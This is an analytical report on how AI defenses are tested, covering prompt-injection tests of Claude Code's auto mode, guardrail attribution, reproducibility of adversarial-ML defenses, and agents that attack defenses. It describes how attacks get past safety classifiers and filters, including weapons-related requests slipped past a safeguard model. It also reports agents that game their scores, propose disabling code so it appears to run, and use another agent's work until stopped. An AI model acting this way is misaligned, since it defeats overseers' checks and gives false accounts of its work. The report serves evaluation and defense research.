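A dispute in August 2026 shows how two outside tests of one product can give opposite impressions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It used to ask the user to approve many of these actions. In auto mode, a classifier checks them instead and blocks those that look destructive or reach outside the user's environment. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many customers on August 14. The pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet (2026) explains in *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* that the classifier receives the actions the agent requests but not their results,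 which could contain planted instructions aimed at the classifier.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test the company commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm wrote 72 prompt-injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The attempts succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode of OpenAI's programming agent.

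On August 26, the independent security researcher Johann Rehberger published a very different result for Opus 5 in auto mode. In his attack, asking Claude Code to summarize a web page ended with his code running on the computer. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he tried three variants five times each and succeeded in 60% to 80% of the runs.

| | Trajectory Labs | Rehberger |
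|---|---|---|
| Relationship to Anthropic | commissioned | outside researcher |
| Size of test | 72 scenarios, 10 runs each | 3 variants, 5 runs each |
| Result for Opus 5 in auto mode | 0% | 60–80% |

The percentages measure different things. Trajectory Labs' figure is an average over many scenarios, with attacks tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Rehberger's figure is the reliability of an attack he had already developed for this product and could keep revising until it worked, as a real attacker could. These results do not show that 60% to 80% of all attacks on Claude Code succeed. Crosley also notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the samples were small. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true reliability anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

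The tests also covered different failures. Trajectory Labs looked for cases where planted instructions led the agent to leak data, commit fraud or help steal passwords. In Rehberger's attack, the danger came from the files the agent was working with, and the agent never followed a planted instruction. Willison (2026), a software developer, initially called the attack a prompt injection but corrected himself after a reader objected. Rehberger's result therefore doesn't contradict the 0% for planted instructions.

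Rehberger's result undermines some broader claims. Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic telling a conference audience, before the test was published, that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack." In another post, he quotes a colleague of hers who wanted to title the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". The "lethal trifecta" is the combination of conditions that makes prompt injection dangerous. Willison was doubtful at the time. Anthropic is more careful in the announcement, where it says that auto mode does not eliminate risk and that the test left out the safeguards built into the company's browser extension.

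In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude detected the harmful program and issued a command to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. An average over planted-instruction scenarios would not reveal this kind of failure, in which a safeguard interferes with the cleanup. The AI Now Institute also built an attack that ran unauthorized code through Claude Code and its OpenAI counterpart when people used them to look for security flaws.

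None of this shows that Trajectory Labs did poor work or favored its client. It kept its scenarios secret from Anthropic, so the company could not tune its product to them. Anthropic also had relevant expertise, since Carlini, who helped break many of the image defenses, contributed to its announcement. But a commissioned test covers only what the contract specifies, and readers may take "no attack succeeded" as a statement about the product when it describes 72 scenarios. Ten runs of the same scenario are also likely to turn out alike. If they always did, the test would amount to 72 observations, and a true success rate of up to about 4% on similar scenarios could still produce no successes.

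In a second paid evaluation of auto mode, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic some of its successful attacks, waited for Anthropic to improve the classifier, and then tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. This is more informative than a single result of zero because it shows that the attacks could succeed and that the improvement carried over to new ones. It also shows that a paid evaluator can find failures and that a client can publish them.

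Auto mode may still protect most people better than the approval prompts it replaced. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work in a practice environment and showed each one a dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers weren't protecting their own files, which may have made them careless, but Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts in real work. The commands weren't designed to evade the classifier, so the 89% doesn't measure protection against someone like Rehberger.

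Willison describes an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 that resisted 6,000 outside attempts to extract a secret through prompt injection. He takes this as evidence that developers' training against such attacks is working. He still advises against using such a system where one successful attack could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't rule out a later success.

### How much the guardrail contributes

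The Trajectory Labs test provides little evidence about the auto mode classifier itself. With permission checks switched off, attacks on the three Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or in about two of 2,160 attempts, so auto mode could have prevented at most two successes. Either the models resisted the attacks on their own or the attacks were too weak to test the classifier.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, study this problem directly. They placed a guardrail, a separate program that blocks harmful requests, in front of a language model that can also refuse by itself. Researchers usually count all the refusals together and credit them to the defense. But a blocked request never reaches the model, so an evaluator can count the two kinds separately and calculate:

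Guardrail's share = requests the guardrail blocked / (requests the guardrail blocked + requests the model refused)

In one test with 100 harmful requests in disguised wording, the guardrail blocked 28 and the model refused 34 of the rest. The guardrail therefore accounted for 28 of the 62 requests stopped, or 45%. Across two models and two kinds of disguise, this share ranged from 41% to 45%.

The guardrail's share depended on the input it received. The guardrail handles only text, so when the request arrived as an image, it blocked nothing and its share was 0%. When the evaluators gave it the original request without the disguise, it blocked 98 of 100, its share rose to 99%, and attack success fell from 25–48% to 1%. A guardrail in real use would not have the undisguised request, because the attacker sends only the disguised one.

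This last setting is easy to create by accident. The reference code for one defense, ECSO, has a single field for the prompt, so it can't distinguish what the attacker sent from the request recorded in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in four other published testing programs and in the benchmark itself. An evaluator who reuses such code unchanged may give the defense information it would never have in practice. ECSO's biggest measured reduction in attack success shrank from 63 points to 3 when the defense received only what the attacker had sent, and the remaining 3 points could be due to chance.

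The main figures come from one guardrail and two freely available models, but the researchers confirmed the pattern on 20 more test conditions after writing down their predictions. A guardrail's share also doesn't measure how much harm it prevents. If the model would have refused every request anyway, a guardrail that blocked them all first would have a share of 100% and prevent no harm. Measuring the benefit requires running the same attacks with and without the guardrail. On one model that complied with 60% of the harmful requests in images, a guardrail that could read images cut attack success to 2%, while two text-only guardrails left it at 59% and 61%.

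## Whether outsiders can rerun a defense

An outsider who wants to check a published defense needs a copy of it. Designers may release an artifact (the code, trained model and data behind a paper), but many release only part of one or nothing. Depending on what was released, an outsider may be able to rerun the designers' code, attack their trained model, or only rebuild the defense from the paper, and a result that disagrees with the published number means something different in each case.

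### Three ways to repeat a result

Suppose a paper reports that a defended model keeps 60% accuracy under attack. With the designers' code, an outsider can rerun the whole experiment, including the attack. Getting 60% again confirms that the published number came from this code, but it doesn't show whether the attack was any good. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) note in *Get in Researchers; We’re Measuring Reproducibility* that errors in the code carry over into a study that reruns it. Sabre's evaluation code contained such an error, which an exact rerun would have repeated.

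A rerun may give 45% rather than the published number because the outsider has newer software, lacks a file, or trained a new model that came out somewhat differently. The published number could also be wrong, but the outsider has to rule out these other causes before saying so.

An outsider who has the designers' trained model can write a better attack instead of rerunning theirs. This is the most informative check because both sides measure the same network. If a paper claims 60% accuracy under attack and the new attack lowers it to 30% while staying within the paper's limits, the claim is false. If accuracy stays at 60%, the claim holds against one more attack.

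An outsider who has only the paper must program and train the defense from its description. If the copy scores low, the defense may be weak or the copy may be bad. For example, the rebuilt copy of closed-loop control scored well below the published figure even under an attack like the designers' own. A matching figure is better evidence from a rebuilt copy than from a rerun of the original code, because a separately written program is unlikely to contain the same bug. It is still little evidence of robustness if the outsider also copied a weak attack from the paper.

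For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 papers without looking at their authors' code. He usually counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims, and he succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%. Success was strongly associated with whether the authors answered his emails, which suggests that papers often leave out necessary details. It was not clearly associated with whether they had published code, but he had avoided reading that code. Raff chose papers from across machine learning according to his own interests, so 63.5% is not an estimate for defenses.

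### How much published code runs

Olszewski and colleagues surveyed 744 papers from four leading computer security conferences between 2013 and 2022. All involved training a machine learning model, but many for purposes other than defending one, such as detecting malware or guessing passwords. They found code for 298 of the papers (40%). They spent up to an hour getting each program to work, trained models for up to ten hours, and accepted a result within 5% of the published figure.

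Of the 298 artifacts, 56% did not run, 20% ran and reproduced the paper's results, and 4% ran but gave different results. The rest ran but lacked some of the inputs or outputs needed for a comparison. About 59 of the 744 papers, or 8%, therefore had code that reproduced their results. Later papers quote different figures for the share that ran because the study gives it as 44% in one place and 42% in another, and its counts for the separate conferences imply about 46%.

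When the code produced a comparable number, that number agreed with the paper in about 59 of 70 cases. The main obstacle was missing or broken code. One program printed only "DONE!". Another artifact had more than 70 files and no instructions, and its authors had disabled the main program. A third came without data, and collecting new data required a $1,000 oscilloscope.

The trained model matters most to someone who wants to attack a defense. Only 17% of the artifacts, from about 51 of the 744 papers, included one. To test the other defenses, an outsider has to train a copy, and a faithful copy requires the designers' settings, such as the number of layers in the network. The survey found that 312 papers described these settings fully, 165 partly, and 267 not at all.

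A determined attacker would probably face lower failure rates than these, since someone who cared about one defense would spend more than an hour on it. However, when two attempts at an artifact had different outcomes, the researchers recorded the more favorable one, which lowered the reported rates.

Five of the survey's nine authors and eight other researchers repeated the survey at four smaller, more applied conferences. Their paper, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), covered all kinds of security papers from 2013 to 2023 and reported the machine learning papers separately.

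| Survey | Papers | With artifacts | Share of artifacts that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading conferences, machine learning | 744 | 298 (40%) | 44% |
| Applied conferences, all topics | 2,009 | 579 (29%) | 35% |
| Applied conferences, machine learning only | 324 | 115 (35%) | 39% |

Only 78 of the 2,009 papers (3.9%) had code that ran and was meant to reproduce the paper's results. Many other artifacts were general tools or demonstrations. The researchers also found 56 broken links, more than half of them in papers from the latest four years. Running the code can also be risky. One program switched off a memory protection on the tester's computer and left it off, and its instructions didn't mention this.

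Sharing code has become more common, however. In 2013, 3.3% of papers at the applied conferences had code, and 0.8% had code that the researchers could run. By 2023, these shares had risen to 50.2% and 21.0%. Working code may have increased partly because newer programs are still compatible with current software. If so, some of the code that ran in this survey will stop running in a few years.

### Whether artifact committees help

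Some conferences appoint an artifact committee, a group of volunteers who try to run the code of accepted papers. Authors choose whether to submit their code, and the committee's findings do not affect the paper's acceptance. The committee awards badges for code that is available, code that runs, and code that reproduces the paper's results.

The 2023 survey compared the share of papers with code before and after 2020, when USENIX Security became the first of the four leading conferences to appoint a committee. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). This is a weak test of whether committees lead more papers to share code, because it apparently pooled all four conferences, and the other three had no committee in those years.

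The 2025 study could compare two conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, that both introduced artifact evaluation committees in 2017. At ACSAC, artifacts the committee had evaluated were more likely to run than those it had not, by somewhere between 7 and 54 percentage points. At WiSec, evaluated artifacts could be anywhere from 18 points less likely to 27 points more likely to run, so the data don't show whether the committee helped.

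Olszewski and colleagues suggest that the procedure matters. ACSAC's committee works with authors for about a month, reporting problems and letting them fix the code. WiSec's committee tries to reproduce the results and then tells the authors the outcome. The explanation is plausible, but authors whose code already works are probably also more willing to submit it, so some of ACSAC's advantage may come from who took part.

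A badge also records what the committee could do at the time. The researchers could later run about two thirds of the 22 artifacts that had received a badge for reproduced results at the two conferences. Some of the others needed unreleased data or special equipment such as Android phones. One paper had all three badges even though its online code produced only supplementary figures.

Even a reproducibility badge that is still valid shows only that the designers' own attack on their defense produces the robustness figure they reported. A committee member can check this well without trying a different attack.

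### From 1,652 papers to 46

The most useful count of image defenses that outsiders can rerun is a by-product of *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents by Carlini, Rando and colleagues. They wanted a large collection of defenses for language models to attack, and they had to get each one working first.

The researchers began with 612,495 papers from the previous ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial machine learning, and a language model reduced those to 1,652 that might propose a defense. The researchers dropped papers with no link to code and checked the rest by hand. This left 211 papers that were certainly defenses, had public code, and differed from one another. They then spent a few hours trying to run each defense and could reproduce 46 of the papers.

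The drop from 1,652 to 211 is only partly due to missing code, because it also reflects the removal of papers that were not defenses and dozens of variants of adversarial training that an attacker would treat as the same defense. The drop from 211 to 46 is more informative. Even a team that included several of the people who had broken the best-known defenses could not rerun 165 of the 211 defenses with public code, or 78%, within a few hours.

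In many cases, Carlini and colleagues couldn't install a working combination of supporting software, because a paper's code depended on outdated libraries or its authors hadn't listed what it needed. They say they are not accusing these papers of errors, and they are right not to, since a failed installation isn't evidence that a defense is weak. But it leaves the designers' reported robustness unchecked.

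The evaluators in the 2020 study of adaptive attacks had source code for all thirteen defenses they targeted. They chose recent papers from leading conferences, and a specialist who plans to work for weeks on an attack has good reason to pick a defense that runs. Most defenses reported as broken therefore come from the minority that outsiders can get working.

### Defenses that keep their published number

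If outsiders cannot obtain a defense, they cannot test it, so its published robustness figure stands. Suppose two defenses both report 60% robust accuracy and the true figure for both is 40%. The first team releases its trained model, and outsiders soon measure 42%. The second team releases nothing. A reader who compares the best available figures sees 42% and 60% and will prefer the second defense, even though the two are equally robust.

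RobustBench requires designers to share the trained model with the organizers before it lists a defense in its tables. A defense that doesn't meet this condition still has a robustness figure in its own paper, which later researchers can cite. Croce and Hein also needed a model or code from the designers, so their results can't show how defenses with neither available would have performed.

Missing defenses also make the average robustness gap uncertain. If outsiders have re-tested m of N defenses and found an average gap of g₁, and the average gap of the others would be g₂, then the average over all of them is:

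Average gap = (m · g₁ + (N − m) · g₂) / N

Using the proportions from AutoAdvExBench, suppose 46 of 211 defenses were re-tested and had an average gap of 10 points between reported and independently evaluated robustness. The average gap across all 211 would be 2.2 points if the other 165 had no gap, and 25.6 points if they had an average gap of 30.

Nobody has measured g₂, and it could be larger or smaller than g₁. Designers who are careless with their code may also be careless with their attacks, which would make g₂ larger. But careful designers' code also stops working as it ages. Anyone who applies an average gap from re-evaluated defenses to all published ones is assuming that the two groups are alike.

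Rebuilding a missing defense can show that an idea doesn't work as described, but the result doesn't replace the published number, because the designers can reply that the copy was faulty. Similarly, RobustBench keeps its own higher figure for k-winners-take-all because the lower one came from a different network.

### Products that change between tests

Outsiders can't download most commercial language models. They send prompts to whatever version the company is running that day, and the company may retrain the model, add a filter or change its hidden instructions without changing the product's name. If an attack succeeds 40% of the time in March and 5% in June, the product may have improved or the second tester may have done something differently, and the March version may no longer be available to check.

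Anthropic improved the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode between Apollo Research's two rounds of tests, and SpaceXAI apparently strengthened Grok's biology safeguards between versions 4.3 and 4.5. Readers know that these products changed because Anthropic cooperated with Apollo and SpaceXAI announced a new model number, but they would not know about an unannounced update.

Testers can help tell whether a product has changed by rerunning their old attacks on the same day as the new ones. If attacks that worked reliably in March all fail in June, the product has probably changed. The March figure still describes the version tested then, even if the developer shows that the current product resists the attack, but critics can't use it as a measurement of the current product.

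Models with public weights are easier to preserve. While Tamim, Toufique and Islam (2026) were working on *Forging Tree-Ring*, a student project, the publisher of an image generator they were using withdrew the official copy. They continued with a copy from someone else.

### Whether AI agents can do the re-testing

Much of re-testing is tedious, and there are far more defenses than specialists to test them. An AI agent that could install the code, write an attack and report the result would remove most of this bottleneck. Researchers have tested agents on each of these tasks.

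Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, gave an agent 311 papers from the 2023 survey's dataset and asked it to get the code running. The survey's researchers had run the code for 82 of these papers by following the authors' instructions. The agent ran 23 of those 82, or 28%. It also reported success on 46 papers whose code the survey's researchers could not run as supplied.

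Some of those 46 may be real successes, since the agent could repair small faults. But the claims need checking, because while developing the system, Heye and colleagues saw an agent propose disabling an entire program so that it would "run" without errors. The agent was based on GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already dated when the study appeared, so the 28% is weak evidence about current systems.

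AutoAdvExBench tests whether an agent can attack image defenses. The agent receives a defense's code, a working way to run it, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change them, and must return altered images that the defense mislabels. The 46 reproducible papers yielded 51 implementations, because some papers contain several defenses and outsiders had reimplemented others. The researchers added 24 simplified versions of published defenses, which came from a Google course and were written to be short and easy to analyze.

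| Model | Real code, 51 implementations | Simplified code, 24 implementations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11 (21%) | 13 (54%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 (13% in the paper) | 18 (75%) |

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a caption in the paper gives nine successes on real code instead of six. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses, so the researchers built an agent for this task. They also gave the models the published paper that had broken a defense, but this did not help much.

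Messy code explains much of the difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 real implementations, and in 20 of those cases it failed before any attack because it never got the defense into a form it could work with. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library. They kept calling functions that this version doesn't have, and old software blocks people for much the same reasons.

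These scores don't measure the gap between a defense's reported and independently measured robustness. The benchmark counts a defense as broken if the attack pushes accuracy below half of its ordinary level, which is 45% for a model that labels 90% of unaltered images correctly. An agent that merely confirmed a claimed accuracy of 40% under attack would get credit for a break, while an agent that lowered a claimed 70% to 50% would get none, despite finding a 20-point gap. Carlini and colleagues also warn that they may have run some defenses with poor settings or in simplified form, so a successful attack in the benchmark is not a definitive break.

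But the cost was already low, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defense. Both models in the table date from early 2025 or before, and AI agents have improved a great deal since then.

*Claudini* (2026), a newer study, shows how much AI agents have improved when the code they work with is in good order. Its agent repeatedly proposes, programs and tests an attack algorithm, then uses the result to plan the next one. The agent starts with more than 30 published attacks and a program that scores new ones. Most experiments used Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, with access to the internal parameters of the models it attacked.

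One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a public OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The test used 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agent had not seen. The strongest older attack got 19 of them past the filter, while the best attacks from two separate runs got 30 and 32 past it. The results for the two runs are slightly inflated, because the researchers reported whichever of about 100 versions per run did best on those same 40 requests. They picked the strongest older attack the same way, but from only 33.

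The second target was the large version of Meta SecAlign, one of the prompt-injection defenses that Nasr and colleagues had already broken. In *Claudini*'s test, the attacker only had to make the model print one particular word. The best older attack, after automatic tuning, succeeded 82% of the time, while the agents' best attacks succeeded on all 50 test instructions. The agents had developed these attacks on unrelated models and a different task, so it is unlikely that the attacks merely exploited a quirk of Meta SecAlign.

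*Claudini* argues that automated research of this kind should become the minimum test for any new defense, and that any defense failing it has no credible claim to robustness. In 2020, Croce and Hein proposed the same role for AutoAttack. Such a test is a sound way to reject weak defenses, because a working attack breaks a defense whether a human or an agent wrote it.

Passing the test is weaker evidence about a defense than failing it. The agents made most of their progress by recombining and tuning published attacks, and rarely produced new ideas. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only one older attack instead of the full collection, it did much worse, even with internet access. An unfamiliar kind of defense might therefore pass because nobody has published the idea that would break it. The paper presents its results as a lower bound on what research agents can do.

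The agents also need supervision. After one agent ran out of real improvements, it began to exploit the scoring, for example by making the attack text longer than the rules allowed. Its scores improved, but the changes didn't help on the requests held back for testing. In another run, an agent based on GPT-5.5 found a second agent's work on the same computers and began to build on it, so the researchers stopped the run and went back to an earlier point. An outsider who relies on such a system has to check its results on fresh data, much as Nasr and colleagues checked successful attacks by hand.

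*Claudini*'s agents also began with a working model, working code and an automatic score. AutoAdvExBench's agents had to assemble much of this from research code, and half of the best agent's failures came at that stage. The two studies also used models of different ages, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement came from better agents and how much from tidier code. *Claudini*'s method needs the trained model, so a conference that adopted it as a minimum test would have to require designers to hand that model over.

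## Why authors' numbers come out higher

Outsiders who get a defense running usually measure less robustness than its designers reported, for several possible reasons. Outsiders add attacks to those the designers tried. Designers may stop attacking once the number looks good, and conferences may mostly accept defenses that seem to work. Designing attacks is also a separate skill from designing defenses, and few people have it. Evaluation code also contains bugs. These explanations can all be true at once, but they would lead to different results, so the published re-tests give some idea of how much each contributes.

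### More attacks or a better one

Adding an attack can only lower a model's measured robustness, so some gap would appear even if every designer did excellent work. This effect was small for the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at the 8/255 limit, where most of the gap came from using a better attack rather than more attacks. Their four attacks together gave a mean gap of 11.5 points, and the ratio attack alone would have given 11.0.

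The ratio attack was new in 2020, so the designers could not have used it, but they had a good substitute in an error measure that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017. It subtracts the correct class's score from the highest wrong score. Croce and Hein compared three error measures on 43 models, using attacks that did not aim at particular wrong classes. The table gives the mean accuracy that remained, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

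| Search procedure | Cross-entropy | 2017 measure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD with its best usual settings | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| AutoAttack's search | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Switching from cross-entropy to the 2017 measure lowered average robust accuracy by 4.4 points, and AutoAttack's new search lowered it by only one or two more. The 2017 measure was less dependable than AutoAttack's ratio, and on individual models it left accuracy up to 21 points higher. Still, many designers could have found much of the gap between their results and the independent ones with a method that was already published.

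Tramèr and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the thirteen defenses they broke. They used almost entirely well-known techniques and called the problem "methodological rather than technical". One exception was the last attack they ran on the ensemble diversity defense, which was developed after the defense was published, but older attacks had already removed most of the defense's accuracy.

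### Computing power and effort

Insufficient computing power can't be the general explanation for designers' higher numbers. According to Croce and Hein, AutoAttack needs about as much computation as the designers had used on average, yet it lowered the published figure for 48 of 49 models. If too little computation were the cause, an outside test using the same amount should have roughly confirmed the designers' numbers.

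A small attack budget can still explain individual cases, because an average can hide large differences. Qin and colleagues tested their own defense with 200 steps from each of 180 starting points, or 36,000 steps per image. AutoAttack takes at most 1,900 gradient steps per image, plus 5,000 random tries. A few evaluations as large as Qin's could raise the average even if most designers used far fewer steps, and Croce and Hein don't report how the budgets were distributed. The ensemble diversity paper used only ten steps, and its reported robustness fell sharply on re-evaluation, mostly because the evaluators used more and larger steps.

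Extra steps often achieve little, however. Croce and Hein found that the standard attack with a fixed step size soon stops making progress, so they consider the number of steps a misleading measure of an attack's strength. The model that looked almost immune did so because its gradients rounded to zero. Dividing its scores by a constant before computing the error made the attack much more effective, with almost no extra computation. A designer who didn't know about the rounding could have run the original attack for much longer without discovering the problem.

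This also limits how much of the gap comes from designers stopping early. If they had stopped as soon as they liked the number, running the same kind of attack for longer should usually lower it, as it did for ensemble diversity. But for seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models with the largest gaps, even a well-tuned cross-entropy attack gave a figure close to or above the published one. Those designers needed a different attack, though some might have looked for one if the first result had disappointed them.

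Qin's defense was the only model whose published figure AutoAttack didn't lower, and the two results differed by only 0.03 points, so designers can measure their own defenses accurately. It is unclear from this case whether effort or skill explains the accuracy, because Qin's team had both. Qin also co-authored the method of targeting each wrong class in turn, which Tramèr and colleagues later used to break others' defenses.

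### Knowing what to attack

Carlini and others published guidelines for testing defenses in 2019, but Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow them could get the evaluation wrong. Such mistakes are better evidence of a lack of skill or tools than of a lack of good will.

Most of the designers in the 2020 study had also tried adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues write that designers often reuse an attack that broke an earlier defense without changing it to fit the new one. They suspect that attack papers are part of the cause, because these usually present only the final, successful attack. Without the failed attempts and the reasoning behind it, readers can copy the attack but don't learn how to devise one.

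The table shows four defenses on which the evaluators succeeded by choosing a better target for the attack.

| Defense | Designers' approach | Evaluators' approach | CIFAR-10 accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative classifiers | Attack every component at once | Attack the one component that largely decides the answer | 1% |
| Detector that adds noise and checks for changes | Run standard attacks, averaged over the noise | Imitate the scores of a natural image from another class | 0% |
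| Classifier with a new training objective | Raise the usual cross-entropy error | Raise the error measure the classifier was trained on | under 0.5% |
| Detector that combines two tests | Optimize a four-part error measure | Make a confidently mislabeled image, then move it back toward the original | under 1% |

The evaluators' attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own. The designers of the last defense had clearly worked hard, but their four-part measure was difficult to optimize, and two of its parts had no usable gradient. An experienced attacker would have distrusted the complexity and looked for a way around it. (Tramèr and colleagues are attack specialists, so they have some interest in the view that attacks require specialists. But anyone can run their attacks, because they released the code.)

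The two groups disagree about the remedy. Croce and Hein blame the lack of a test that works without tuning, and built AutoAttack to provide one. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic tool can replace an attack designed by hand, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it. Both studies tested four of the same defenses. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two of them, while the custom attacks broke both completely, so a good tool can make up for some of an evaluator's missing skill but not all of it.

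### Why bugs raise the number

Bugs can explain a consistent gap because they are more likely to raise a robustness figure than to lower it. A mistake in an attack usually makes the attack weaker, which makes the defense look stronger. If a mistake in the defense ruins its accuracy, the designers will notice the bad result and look for the cause.

Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, write that researchers who develop statistical methods tend to accept a competing method's poor results but search stubbornly for a programming error when their own method does badly. In a defense paper, the attack is in the position of the competing method, because the defense's designers hope it will fail.

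A speech-recognition defense in the 2020 study shows how such an error can go unnoticed despite serious testing. The defense compares the transcript of the first part of a recording with the beginning of the full transcript, and treats a mismatch as a sign of an attack. Its designers tried three kinds of attack, one of them close to what Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. The success rate was low even with no limit on how much the attacker could change the recording. Tramèr and colleagues were therefore confident that something was wrong, since an attacker with no limit can replace the recording entirely.

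The attack had several faulty details, the most important of which was how it decided where to cut the transcript. Once these were corrected, it succeeded every time. The median change it needed was 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for a system with no defense.

The paper on error-correcting codes, like Sabre's, reported an impossible result. It claimed nearly 40% accuracy against an attacker who could turn any picture gray, yet it passed peer review at a leading conference. Nobody has counted how often such bugs occur, so their share of the average gap is unknown.

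### Selection by publication

Even if every team tested its defense honestly and fairly well, selective publication could still leave many inflated numbers in the literature. Suppose 100 teams each try a new idea for a defense, and only ten of the ideas work. Each team's tests expose a useless idea 80% of the time, and teams publish only when the defense seems to work. The teams then publish 28 defenses, ten that work and 18 that don't. Better tests would break those 18, or 64% of the published defenses.

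This filter operates in neighboring fields. Boulesteix and colleagues surveyed papers on methods for sorting data into classes, published from 2010 to 2012 in seven journals of machine learning, statistics and bioinformatics (the analysis of biological data by computer). None of the 43 papers that introduced a new method and tested it on real data reported that it did worse than existing ones. Roughly a third of them claimed that the new method was generally better, a third claimed a specific advantage, and the rest said only that it did about as well as others. Of the 12 papers that only compared existing methods, five named no clear winner.

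Peer review also lets through errors that make security tools look better than they are. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. The mistakes include choosing a detector's alarm threshold on the test data and training a malware detector on programs that appeared after the ones in the test. Such mistakes can inflate results even when no attacker is trying to defeat the system. However, the study doesn't compare designers with outsiders, who could make the same mistakes.

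For defenses, the size of the selection effect is unknown because nobody has a record of those that designers tested, found weak and abandoned.

### Author advantage without an attacker

Studies of ordinary software and prediction models can show whether authors report better numbers even in tests without attacks. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) examined methods for cleaning up raw data from a chip that reads chemical marks on DNA. It looked for pairs of methods that had been compared both by the newer method's authors and by later researchers with no stake in either method. Using the same pairs matters because newer methods should be somewhat better if the field is making progress.

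| Unit of comparison | Newer method wins, in its own paper | Newer method wins, in later neutral comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 94.7% (18 of 19) | 64.3% (49.5 of 77) |
| Separate tests within papers | 83.2% (136.5 of 164) | 61.2% (408.5 of 667) |

The newer methods were better on average, but by less than the papers introducing them suggested. Buchka and colleagues acknowledge that the person who extracted the data knew which papers were neutral and expected this result. They also recorded only which method won, not by how much, and counted ties as half a win.

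Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, ran something closer to an experiment. They took two methods for sorting cancer patients into subtypes and two for finding genes that behave differently between groups of samples. They reproduced each paper's evaluation, then tested each method under the conditions used for the other method in its pair. Three of the four did worse, and the change of datasets had the largest effect. This was surprising for the cancer methods, because both teams had used the same kinds of data from the same public archive.

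NEMO, the cancer method that held up, was originally tested under conditions its authors had used in an earlier comparison of other people's methods, so they had fixed most of the test before they could know which choices would favor NEMO. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that authors tend to unintentionally choose tests that favor their own methods.

Nießl and colleagues attribute the drop only partly to the original authors' interest in success. Nießl's team had to choose settings for methods they hadn't invented, and may have chosen badly. They may also have tested some methods on tasks those methods were never meant for. With only four methods, the experiment can show that these causes are plausible but can't measure their effects.

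The same question arises with medical software. Epic Systems, the health-records company, sells hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A common score for such models is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for the model's first version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies and found a score of 0.65.

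Part of this difference comes from where the model was tested. In one of the studies, its score ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals, a spread about as wide as the gap between Epic's figures and the outside ones. All nine results were still below Epic's range. Outside figures aren't always lower. For Epic's model for predicting which patients will deteriorate, Patel and colleagues found 0.79, compared with the company's 0.80. The later study *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* gives 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 of the sepsis model in four health systems. That is mostly above the range Epic claimed for version 1, although the new version still produced many false alarms.

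These studies make it likely that defense papers have some author advantage too, since designers of defenses also choose their tests, debug their own work more carefully and publish successes. But the studies are a poor guide to its size, because outside testers of medical models use new patients, while outside testers of image defenses usually attack the same network on the same images. A change of population therefore can't cause the gaps found for image defenses.

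An outsider's lack of skill can either lower or raise the measured result. Outsiders who don't know how to use a statistical method will get worse results from it than its authors did, but outsiders who don't know how to attack a defense will make it look more robust than an expert would. Someone who has to rebuild a defense before attacking it can both rebuild it badly and attack it badly.

### What outside testers gain

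Outside testers have incentives too. Boulesteix and colleagues call a comparison neutral only if it is the main purpose of the paper, its authors have no strong stake in any of the methods, and they choose the methods, data and measures on reasonable grounds. The AutoAttack study was independent of the defenses' designers, but it was not neutral by this standard. Croce and Hein were introducing a new set of attacks, and lower robustness figures made those attacks look better. They state that the main goal of the evaluation was to show how effective the attacks were.

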